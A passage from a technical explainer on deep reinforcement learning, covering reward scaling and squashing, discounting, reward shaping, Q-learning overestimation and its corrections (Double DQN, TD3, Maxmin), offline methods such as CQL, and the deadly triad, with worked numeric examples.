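The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. In the aerial combat game Time Pilot, it learned to shoot down the mothership quickly, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more over a whole game. So the Pop-Art agent wasn't maximizing the score, even though it trained on the true rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents short-sighted.

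### One network for all the games

The problem of scale gets worse when one network learns many games, because the games with the largest updates have the most influence on the shared weights. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) shows that clipping rewards doesn't fully solve this. A game that gives a reward every second produces much larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute, even if every reward is 1. Returns also grow as the agent improves.

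They added Pop-Art to IMPALA, an agent that trains a policy with the help of a critic. The critic had a separate output, mean and spread for each of the 57 games. The policy wasn't told which game it was playing and had to work this out from the screen. These are the median scores across the games, as a percentage of human performance:

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
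| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without Pop-Art, the agent learned almost nothing from unclipped rewards in at least half the games, but when it used Pop-Art, removing the clipping lowered its score by less than four percentage points.

### Squashing the values

Pohlen and colleagues took another approach, which compresses large values much more than small ones. Their squashing function is

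h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

It turns 1 into 0.42, 100 into 10.05 and 1,600 into 55.0, so a ghost still counts for much more than a single point, but about 130 times as much instead of 1,600. The network learns squashed action values. Rewards only add up correctly in points, however, so the program has to undo the squashing before it adds the reward, and then squash the sum:

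y = h( r + γ h⁻¹(maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)) )

Here h⁻¹ is the inverse of h and turns a squashed value back into points. If the network's best output for the next screen is 10.05, h⁻¹ turns it into 100 points. When the agent eats a 1,600-point ghost and γ = 0.99, the sum is then 1,600 + 0.99 × 100 = 1,699, and the network trains towards h(1,699) = 57.2.

Because h always rises with z, squashing doesn't change the order of two certain outcomes. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if nothing in the environment is random. With randomness, the best policy can change, because the network then learns an average of squashed returns. Suppose one action always brings 100 points, while another brings 220 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble is worth 110 points on average, but the agent will take the certain 100, because its squashed value is 10.05 and the gamble's average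 squashed value is only about 8.0.

The theory also gives little assurance of convergence in such environments. The general proof by Pohlen and colleagues requires a discount factor below about 0.02 for this function, but they used 0.999.

Their agent also learned from recordings of an expert human player, and its best version beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. Its standard version scored 216 in Bowling, where Rainbow, an earlier DQN variant trained on clipped rewards, scored 30. The recordings and the longer horizon may account for part of that difference. In tests on six games, the agent did significantly worse when squashing was removed or replaced with Pop-Art. Pohlen and colleagues suggest that Pop-Art did worse because the recordings contained large rewards from the start, before its statistics had time to adjust.

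### When rewards grow during a game

Squashing became the dominant way to learn from unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021). Agent57 is among the agents that used it.

Dann and Thangarajah also found a weakness in both squashing and Pop-Art. They built a game called Ponglantis, which starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored ten points. As soon as the Pop-Art agent reached Atlantis, σ grew so much that the errors from Pong became tiny. The agent still had to play Pong well to reach the larger rewards, and it made no meaningful progress beyond Pong. An agent with squashing got some way into Atlantis. Both essentially failed at a version of Pong in which every point scored doubles the size of later rewards. Rewards grow less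 sharply in Video Pinball, where a bonus multiplier builds up until the player loses the ball, and this may partly explain why Pop-Art did badly there.

Spectral DQN instead splits each reward into parts between −1 and 1 and learns a separate value for each part. For example, a reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, with weights of 1, 2 and 4. This prevents large rewards from drowning out small ones in training, and the weighted sum of the values still gives the full return. Spectral DQN got much further in both games.

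Some recent agents divide the rewards by a running measure of the size of the returns. The agent in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this, and its critic predicts probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of a single number. Researchers often normalize the output of a reward model for similar reasons.

### Discounting changes the objective

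A game's score is the plain sum of its rewards, but the agent learns to maximize the discounted sum. At 15 decisions a second, the weights are:

| Delay | Game time | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 decisions | 0.7 seconds | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 decisions | 7 seconds | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 decisions | 67 seconds | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Suppose an agent can have either 1 point now or 2 points 100 decisions from now. At γ = 0.99, the later points are worth 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, so the agent should take the single point. At γ = 0.999, they are worth 1.8, so it should wait. Waiting gives the higher score, but more training at γ = 0.99 would not teach the agent to wait, because taking the single point is already optimal for its discounted objective.

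Even so, Machado and colleagues report that Atari agents generally score higher when they maximize the discounted sum. They mention that discounting discourages agents from putting off scoring. A high discount factor makes learning harder because it brings the values of successive screens closer together, which makes runaway values more likely. Pohlen and colleagues could train with a discount factor of 0.999 only by adding a term to the loss that penalized changes to the next screen's value. Without that term, their agent learned faster at first and then collapsed.

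The mathematical model in the first section treats the discount factor, γ, as part of the problem. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead treats it as a setting of the algorithm in tasks that never end, where the real aim is a high average reward per step. γ is effectively a setting in Atari too, since researchers don't discount the score when they test the agent.

### Treating a lost life as the end

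DQN's rule that a lost life ends the episode also changes the objective. For example, an agent with several lives might choose between sacrificing one for 10 points, which leads to a screen worth 50, and making a safe move that earns nothing now but leads to a screen worth 52. At γ = 0.99, the correct targets are 10 + 0.99 × 50 = 59.5 for the sacrifice and 0.99 × 52 ≈ 51.5 for the safe move, so the sacrifice is better. When a lost life ends the episode, the target for the sacrifice drops to 10, and the agent learns to play safe.

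Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, found that treating the loss of a life as the end of an episode was essential for reproducing DQN's results. In Breakout, scores rose much faster with this rule, although the agent without it caught up about halfway through training, with more variable scores. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent with the rule did better throughout. They find it hard to imagine a game in which losing a life would be the best policy. They also raise a theoretical problem with the rule. Each new "episode" starts wherever the last one stopped, so a Breakout agent that has just played well begins its next life with fewer bricks left to hit.

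Other researchers have found that the rule can hurt learning. *Dopamine* (2018), a reinforcement learning research framework, leaves it off by default. The rule improves results in some of the simpler games, but it stops the agent from learning the full consequences of losing a life. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because the number of lives is game-specific information. The choice affects scores enough that *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) treats results that use information about lives as not comparable with results that don't.

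### Why adding a constant can change behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies every return by that number. Clipping rewards at 1 can change the best policy, because it reduces a reward of 1,600 to 1 but leaves a reward of 1 unchanged.

Adding the same number to every reward looks equally harmless, but it isn't if some episodes last longer than others. Adding c to each reward in an episode of T steps adds

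c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

to the return. When c is positive, long episodes gain more than short ones, and when c is negative, they lose more. Take the maze from the first section, where every step before the exit has a reward of −1. If a program adds 1, every reward becomes zero and, as Naik and colleagues point out for a similar grid, all policies are equally good. If it adds 2, every step earns +1 and the best policy is never to leave.

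The same problem can arise when designers add a bonus for each step that looks like progress. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises all values by c/(1 − γ), which is 100c at γ = 0.99, and leaves their order unchanged. The network still has to learn this large shared number, and small errors in it can hide the differences between actions. Naik and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward from every reward, a method they call reward centring. In a task where the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers, Q-learning's values at γ = 0.99 reached about 268 without centring and 0.4 with it. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse as γ approached 1, but Q-learning with centring did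 not. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centring improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested.

Pop-Art can subtract a mean even in tasks where episodes end, because it leaves the rewards unchanged and instead subtracts the mean from the targets, then adds it back to the predictions.

### Reward shaping that cancels out

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide the agent towards a distant goal, can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for moving towards its goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost none while riding away.

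Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is, and adds

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. An agent that moves to a more promising state usually gains reward, and one that moves back has to repay it. Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends after T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

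[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential of every terminal state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state and is therefore the same for every policy. The shaped action values are Q(s,a) − Φ(s), so the best action in each state stays the same even if the potential is badly wrong. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward can guarantee this in every environment.

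The three-state chain from the first section shows the benefit. Its rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. If the designer sets the potentials of the three states to 0, 0.5 and 0.8, the rewards become 0.45, 0.22 and 0.2. The return from the start is still 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.81, but a one-step learner now gets a useful signal on its first move.

This signal comes from the designer, not from the environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial action values are higher by the potential Φ(s). A good potential therefore works like a good initial estimate of the action values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the same potential can guide exploration well or badly, depending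 on the network's initial values and the size of the task's own rewards.

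## Why does Q-learning overestimate, and what corrects it?

The target in Q-learning includes the largest of several value estimates, maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). All of these estimates have errors, and an action with a positive error is more likely to have the largest estimate. The target is therefore too high on average, even when the errors average zero. This is the main cause of overestimation, where the estimated value is higher than the return the policy actually obtains.

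### The bias of a maximum

Suppose that four actions are all worth 10 on the next screen, and that the network's errors are +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5. The estimates are then 11, 9, 10.5 and 9.5. Their average is exactly right, but their maximum is 11. If every error had the opposite sign, the maximum would still be 11. With γ = 0.99, the target for the previous screen is 0.99 too high in both cases. In general,

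E[ maxₐ Q(s,a) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ Q(s,a) ]

where E averages over the errors. The left side is what Q-learning uses, and the right side is what it needs. van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, relates this bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

The bias is worst when the actions are about equally good. But if no error is larger than 1 and one action is better than the rest by more than 2, that action always has the highest estimate, so its errors average out and the maximum has no bias.

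Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz first investigated the problem in Q-learning in 1993. They assumed that the errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. If m actions are equally good and the errors lie between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. van Hasselt and colleagues give a short proof in their paper on Double DQN. A single error is at most x with probability (1 + x)/2. The largest error is at most x only if all m of them are, which has probability ((1 + x)/2)ᵐ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, and its average is

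∫ x · (m/2)((1 + x)/2)ᵐ⁻¹ dx = (m − 1)/(m + 1)

with the integral running from −1 to 1. The result is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.89 for 18, the most that any Atari game has. If the errors lie between −ε and ε instead, the target is too high by γε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

Errors in a real network are neither independent nor evenly spread, so van Hasselt and colleagues also proved a bound that assumes neither. It requires that all m actions have the same true value V, that the errors add up to zero, and that their average square is C, which is greater than zero. Then

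maxₐ Q(s,a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

In the example with four actions, C = (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.625, so the maximum must be at least √(0.625/3) = 0.46 too high, and it is 1 too high. The bound is exact when small, equal positive errors balance one large negative error. Here, that would mean three estimates that are each 0.46 too high and a fourth that is 1.37 too low.

The bound gets smaller as m grows, but the typical bias gets larger. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task with one state and up to 80 actions, each with random rewards averaging zero. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest value was above zero for every number of actions, and it was largest with 80.

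### Errors with and without noise

Random rewards are one source of overestimation. Van Hasselt demonstrated their effect with roulette, where the agent can place any of 170 bets of $1 or walk away with $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. Each bet leads back to the same state, so the target for every bet includes the maximum over 171 noisy estimates. With a step size of 1/n, where n is the number of updates so far, Q-learning valued all the bets between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 rounds of updates to every action. An agent that followed these values would never stop betting. With a step size that shrank more slowly, the values were still between $9.58 and $9.64.

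Overestimation doesn't require noise, however. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions the same true value in every state, and fitted a separate polynomial to each action's exact values at a few sampled states. The polynomials differed because the sampled states differed between actions. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but was less accurate between them, which increased the overestimation. This matters for Atari, where the games are deterministic but the network must estimate values for screens it has never seen.

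### How bootstrapping spreads the error

When the maximum for one screen is 1 too high, the target for the previous screen is 0.99 too high. Once the network has learned that target, the target for the screen before that is 0.98 too high, plus any error added by taking another maximum. The error can therefore grow with the length of the task.

Negative errors don't spread in the same way, because the maximum tends to exclude actions whose values are too low. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate limits on how fast positive and negative errors shrink during training, and the limit for negative errors is tighter. Lee describes this as indirect evidence for the mechanism, since a difference between two upper limits may not appear in every training run.

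An error that is the same everywhere does not harm the policy. If two actions are worth 10 and 9 and both estimates are 5 too high, the estimates are 15 and 14, and the agent still picks the better action. But if only the worse action is overestimated, by 2, the estimates are 10 and 11, and the agent picks the wrong one. Bootstrapping then carries this wrong ranking back to earlier states.

Uneven errors are likely whenever some parts of a task are more random than others. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, analyse a choice between two branches, each of which leads to a set of actions with random rewards. If a branch has k actions with the same average reward and a spread (standard deviation) of σ, then after N tries of each action Q-learning overestimates the branch by at least

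γσ√( log₂k / (πN) )

Suppose the left branch has one action with an average reward of 0.5, and the right branch has 16 actions with an average reward of −0.5 and a spread of 10. With γ = 0.99 and 100 tries of each action, Q-learning overestimates the right branch by at least 1.1. On average, it then estimates the right branch at 0.6 or more and the left at about 0.5, so the worse branch looks better. Halving this lower bound on the overestimate takes four times as many tries.

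Overestimation can also help, because it leads the agent to try actions it would otherwise ignore. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, tested a similar choice, between a guaranteed reward of zero and a branch of eight actions with random rewards. When those rewards averaged +0.1, Q-learning found the best policy fastest. When they averaged −0.1, its overestimates drew it towards the wrong branch, and it found the best policy more slowly than methods that corrected for the bias.

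Designers sometimes make an agent optimistic on purpose by giving rarely tried actions a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience. But the overestimation caused by taking the maximum can persist even for actions the agent has tried many times, as it did in roulette.

### Double Q-learning

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to say how much that action is worth. An error that makes an action look best therefore also inflates the target. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, separates the two jobs. The agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and picks one at random to update after each transition. If it picks Q₁, the update is

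a∗ = argmaxₐ′ Q₁(s′,a′)

Q₁(s,a) ← Q₁(s,a) + α[ r + γQ₂(s′,a∗) − Q₁(s,a) ]

where argmax means the action with the largest value. To update Q₂, the tables swap roles. Each transition updates only one table, so the errors in the two tables come from different experience. The agent can still use all of its experience when it acts, for example by following the average of the two tables.

In the example with four equally good actions, the action selected using Q₁ is the one it overestimates at 11. Q₂'s error for that action is unrelated to the selection, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. The value in the target therefore averages 10, the correct value.

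When the actions differ in value, the target tends to be too low. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and noise makes Q₁ choose the worse one 30% of the time. The target then averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, while the correct value is 10. Van Hasselt proved that this holds generally. The expected estimate is a weighted average of the actions' true values, which can't be higher than the largest of them.

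Double Q-learning converges to the optimal values under conditions much like those for Q-learning. In roulette, it approached the true values much faster than Q-learning did. Van Hasselt also tested both methods on a small grid where each step before the goal gave a random reward of −12 or +10. Double Q-learning found clearly better policies there, but its value estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's.

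In *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) measured the errors on a version of this grid. The correct starting value was 0.36. Q-learning's estimate was 14.4 too high, and Double Q-learning's was 7.2 too low. In blackjack, because of underestimation, the agent tended to stand when it should have drawn another card.

They also show that overestimation depends on ordinary settings such as the discount factor, γ. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the correct starting value is about 181 at γ = 0.999, and DQN's estimate was about 1,459 too high. At γ = 0.97, the correct value is about 34, and DQN's estimate was only 3.5 too high, yet it played just as well. Lowering the discount factor is a simple fix when the agent doesn't need to look far ahead, but it can also change which policy is best, as the Atari examples showed.

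### Double DQN

DQN already has two sets of weights, w for the current network and w⁻ for the target network. Its target uses w⁻ for both jobs:

y = r + γQ(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;w⁻); w⁻)

Double DQN changes one symbol, so that the current network chooses the action and the target network evaluates it:

y = r + γQ(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;w); w⁻)

In the earlier Breakout transition, the reward was zero and the target network's largest output for the next screen was 5.2. Suppose that 5.2 is the value of moving left, but the current network's largest output is for moving right, and the target network's output for moving right is 4.8. DQN's target is 0.99 × 5.2 = 5.148, and Double DQN's is 0.99 × 4.8 = 4.752. With the same target network, Double DQN's target can never be higher than DQN's, because no action's value can exceed the maximum.

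van Hasselt and colleagues chose this design because it required no extra network and almost no extra computation. The two sets of weights are not independent, though. Just after each copy they are identical, and Double DQN is then the same as DQN. Giving them the opposite jobs, with the target network choosing and the current network evaluating, turned out to be less stable than either method in a 2018 comparison of divergence rates.

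### The test on 49 Atari games

van Hasselt and colleagues trained both methods for 200 million frames on each of the 49 games from the *Nature* paper, with settings that Mnih and colleagues had tuned for DQN. At regular intervals they averaged the network's highest value over the screens the agent visited. After training, they ran the best policy they had found and worked out the discounted return that really followed each screen. If the estimates had no bias, the two averages would match.

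DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by widely varying amounts. In Pong the excess was small and DQN still played perfectly. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates became enormous, and scores fell as they rose. Double DQN learned much more stably in these two games. van Hasselt and colleagues therefore attribute the falling scores to overestimation rather than to a general instability in off-policy learning with neural networks. The comparison supports this well, because they changed only the target.

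The median score across the games, as a percentage of human performance, rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, but not every game improved:

| Game | DQN | Double DQN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,012 | 15,150 |
| Road Runner | 18,257 | 48,377 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 5,204 |
| Breakout | 401 | 375 |
| Atlantis | 85,950 | 64,758 |
| Centipede | 8,309 | 4,139 |

A harder test started each game from a position that a human expert had reached, so memorizing a sequence of actions from the usual start did not help. The median score was 47.5% for DQN, 88.4% for Double DQN, and 116.7% for Double DQN after van Hasselt and colleagues tuned it. One of their changes was to copy the weights a third as often, which gave the two networks more time to differ.

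### Deep Double Q-learning

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that Double DQN uses only part of Double Q-learning. It chooses and evaluates the action with different weights, but it trains only one set, and the other is an old copy of that set with many of the same errors. In their tests on 57 Atari games, Double DQN still overestimated in all except Montezuma's Revenge.

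Their method trains two value functions, with weights w₁ and w₂, and each learns from the other. Both also have target copies. The target for updating w₁ is

y₁ = r + γQ(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;w₁⁻); w₂⁻)

and the target for w₂ swaps the two sets of weights. Every target stays fixed until the next copy, whereas in Double DQN the choice of action can change whenever the current network does. The two value functions train on separate random minibatches from one replay memory, but they are not separate networks. They share every layer except the last, which has one set of outputs for each.

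Nagarajan and colleagues trained each method five times per game. Deep Double Q-learning scored higher than Double DQN on 47 of the 57 games and overestimated less on 42. Its aggregate score, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 31% higher. Deep Double Q-learning made updates half as often as Double DQN, so they checked whether this explained the results. Doubling its updates lowered its scores, but it still overestimated less than Double DQN. Halving Double DQN's updates didn't improve its scores.

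Separating the value functions more reduced the bias further but didn't improve the scores. With two complete networks, the agents often underestimated values, and the gain over Double DQN was 23% instead of 31%. Splitting the replay memory as well, so that no transition trained both networks, lowered the estimates even more and hurt the scores badly. Each network then had less data to learn from, and neither could use what the other had learned about the screen.

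### Taking the smaller of two critics

A robot's motors can accept any force within a range, so a program can't list every action and pick the one with the largest value. Actor-critic methods for such tasks instead train a policy network to output the action that the critic rates highest. Like taking a maximum, this training favors actions whose values the critic overestimates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that this leads to overestimation under mild assumptions, and measured clear overestimation in DDPG, a widely used actor-critic method.

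Double DQN's correction made little difference when tried in actor-critic methods, because the policy changes slowly and the current and target networks stay too similar. Training two critics separately and having each evaluate the other's choices, as in Double Q-learning, worked better but still left some overestimation. The critics shared some errors because they learned from the same replay memory and from each other. In some states the second critic's value was higher than the first's, so the correction raised the target instead of lowering it.

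Their method, TD3, uses the smaller of the two values:

y = r + γ min( Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) )

Here a′ is the policy's action in the next state plus a little random noise, which stops the policy from exploiting a narrow peak in the critics' values. If the critics put a′ at 12 and 9 when it is really worth 10, the target uses 9. TD3 also updates the policy only once for every two updates of the critics, so that the critics' errors have time to shrink. These are its average returns on four simulated robots, with and without the minimum:

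| Robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

The minimum made a large difference on three of the robots, and on HalfCheetah it cost a little.

Taking the smaller of two critics' values can also make the values too low. If the critics have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the smaller value is 0.33 too low on average, just as the maximum over two equally good actions with such errors is 0.33 too high. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because underestimates spread less. The policy avoids actions whose values are too low and favors those whose values are too high, so overestimates enter more targets. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a later variant that reduces the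 underestimation by using a weighted mix of the minimum and the average of the two critics.

### More critics, and penalties for disagreement

Lan and colleagues worked out how the bias changes with the number of critics. Their Maxmin Q-learning keeps N estimates of each action's value, takes the smallest for each action, and then takes the largest of these over the actions. When all m actions are equally good and the errors are independent and between −1 and 1, the average bias before discounting is

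1 − 2 · m! / [ (m + 1/N)(m − 1 + 1/N) … (1 + 1/N) ]

With N = 1 this is (m − 1)/(m + 1), the bias of ordinary Q-learning. The formula gives these values for the smallest and largest sets of actions in Atari:

| Critics | Bias with 4 actions | Bias with 18 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.24 | 0.13 |
| 5 | −0.35 | −0.02 |

Three critics nearly remove the bias when there are four actions, but 18 actions require five critics. The right number also depends on how much the actions' true values differ, which the designer doesn't know. If the critics split the data, each has larger errors than a single critic trained on all of it would.

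Li and colleagues adjust the bias with only two tables. They select the K actions with the highest values in the first table, then use the largest value the second table gives for any of those actions. With K = 1, this is Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate. If K equals the number of actions, the method takes an ordinary maximum over the second table and overestimates. An intermediate K should suit the task, but the designer still has to find it.

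A fixed setting treats every state alike, although the errors are larger in some states than in others. Döring and colleagues instead have the agent learn the whole range of possible returns for each action, and move towards Double Q-learning where that range is wide. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, use the critics' disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. Their target is

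y = r + γ( Q_min − ασ )

where Q_min is the smallest of the critics' values, σ is the standard deviation of those values, and α here is the strength of the penalty. Critics at 12 and 9 have a standard deviation of 1.5, so with α = 0.2 the value in the target is 9 − 0.3 = 8.7. If the critics were at 9.1 and 9, the penalty would be only 0.01.

On six simulated robot tasks, adding this penalty to TD3 raised the average return by 18.5%, and adding it to SAC, a related method that also encourages random actions, raised it by 18.8%. Both figures are for α = 0.2, the best of four settings. The penalty depends on the critics disagreeing, so it is zero when they all overrate an action by the same amount. This can easily happen because they learn from the same transitions and targets.

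### How trying an action corrects its value

An agent that gathers its own experience has another safeguard against overestimation. If it overrates an action, it is likely to take that action and observe the actual outcome.

Suppose an action is worth about 2, but the agent's estimate is 12, and the best alternative has an estimate of 10. The agent takes the overrated action, gets no reward, and reaches a state that it correctly values at 2. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1.98. If the step size is 0.1, the estimate falls from 12 to 11.0. After two more tries it falls to 10.1 and then 9.3, which is below the alternative's 10, so the agent switches to the alternative.

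Underrated actions don't get the same correction, because the agent tries them only at random. Fujimoto and colleagues argue for preferring low estimates, but a drawback is that an action the policy avoids may keep its wrong value for a long time.

Trying an overrated action also corrects its value only as accurately as the target is estimated. In the example, the next state's estimate was right, but if it had been too high as well, the agent would have had to continue to a state where a reward or the end of the episode revealed the mistake.

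### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't gather more. This is useful where trying new actions would be expensive or dangerous. Q-learning seems well suited to this setting because it is off-policy.

However, the target takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, including actions that nobody took there. The network estimates the values of these untried actions from what it has learned about similar states and actions. If one of these estimates is much too high, the maximum will select it, and the dataset has no transition for that action to correct the error. The error can then spread to earlier states, and the policy learns to choose the untried action.

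Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed this with two DDPG agents controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both agents learned from the same transitions with the same algorithm, but only one acted to collect them. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active agent's remained stable. The only difference was that the data came from the active agent's policy, so that agent could test the actions it overrated.

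Better data didn't solve the problem. When the passive agent learned from a million of an expert's transitions, it quickly began choosing actions the expert had never taken, because its critic rated them highly. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. A more varied dataset, from an agent that took very random actions, still led to unstable values and poor performance.

In the tabular case, Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the best policy for a world in which every untried action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If an untried action's value starts at 100, it stays at 100 however long training continues.

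### Conservative methods and their cost

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, limits the agent to actions like those in the data. A separate network learns to generate actions that the recorded policy might have taken in a given state. The agent adjusts these slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. In a task with finitely many states and actions and no randomness, the tabular version is guaranteed to do at least as well as the recorded policy from any state in the dataset.

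Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, doesn't restrict the actions but lowers the values of those that the data doesn't support. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. In the form that *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives, the network minimizes

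α( E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_β[Q(s,a)] ) + ½E[ (Q(s,a) − y)² ]

All the averages are over states in the dataset. E_μ also averages over the actions the agent's current policy would choose, and E_β over the actions in the data. The strength of the penalty is set by α.

For example, suppose every record of a certain state shows action A, with a target of 8, while the network gives the untried action B a value of 12. The current policy chooses B, so the penalty is α(12 − 8). Training reduces the penalty by lowering B's value and raising A's. The squared error keeps A's value near 8, but B has no recorded target, so its value keeps falling. Once it falls below A's, the policy chooses A, both averages equal A's value, and the penalty is zero.

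With a large enough α, the estimated value of the agent's policy in each state, averaged over its actions, is no higher than the true value. Some actions that are common in the data may still be overestimated, because the penalty raises their values. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also says that the benefit depends on choosing α well. If α is too small, overestimated actions remain attractive, and if it is too large, the penalty outweighs the evidence from the recorded rewards.

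The main drawback is that the agent may miss a better policy. If B really is worth 12, CQL will still lower its value and the agent will choose A. The agent can't try B, so it has no way to tell whether B is good or overrated. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared the offline methods that existed before CQL on data from a single policy, and none of them did better than the policy that produced the data.

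## Why can value estimates become unstable, and do larger networks help?

Overestimated values usually stop rising eventually, but under some conditions they keep growing with every update, even if every reward is zero and the target contains no maximum.

Value estimates can become unstable when a method combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the "deadly triad" in their textbook on reinforcement learning. DQN does all three, since it uses a network instead of a table, computes targets from its own estimates, and trains on data from old, partly random policies.

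### Two states and one weight

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the mechanism with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. State s₁ always leads to s₂, and in the version here s₂ always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has a single weight, w. Its estimate is w for s₁ and 2w for s₂, so it would be exactly right with w = 0.

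Now suppose the learner updates only s₁. The target is 0 + γ × 2w and the current estimate is w, so the TD error is (2γ − 1)w and the update is

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, the target is 1.98 and the first update raises w to 1.098. But the same update also raises the estimate for s₂ to 2.196, so the next target is 2.174. The error has grown from 0.98 to 1.076, although the update was meant to reduce it. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because w grows whenever γ is above ½.

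On-policy learning would fix this. When the learner updates s₂, the target is 1.98w and the estimate is 2w, so the error is −0.02w. The estimate changes twice as fast as w, which doubles the update, so w is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.996. This correction is small, but an agent that follows the transitions visits s₁ once and then stays in s₂. After 24 updates of s₂, the corrections have more than cancelled the update of s₁, and w keeps shrinking towards zero. If the learner instead updates both states equally often with a small step size, w still grows when γ is above 5/6.

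Removing either of the other ingredients also stops the growth. If the values were stored in a table, updating s₁ would leave the estimate for s₂ at 2, so the estimate for s₁ would settle at 1.98, which is wrong but stable. With a Monte Carlo target, which would be zero, each update would multiply w by 0.9.

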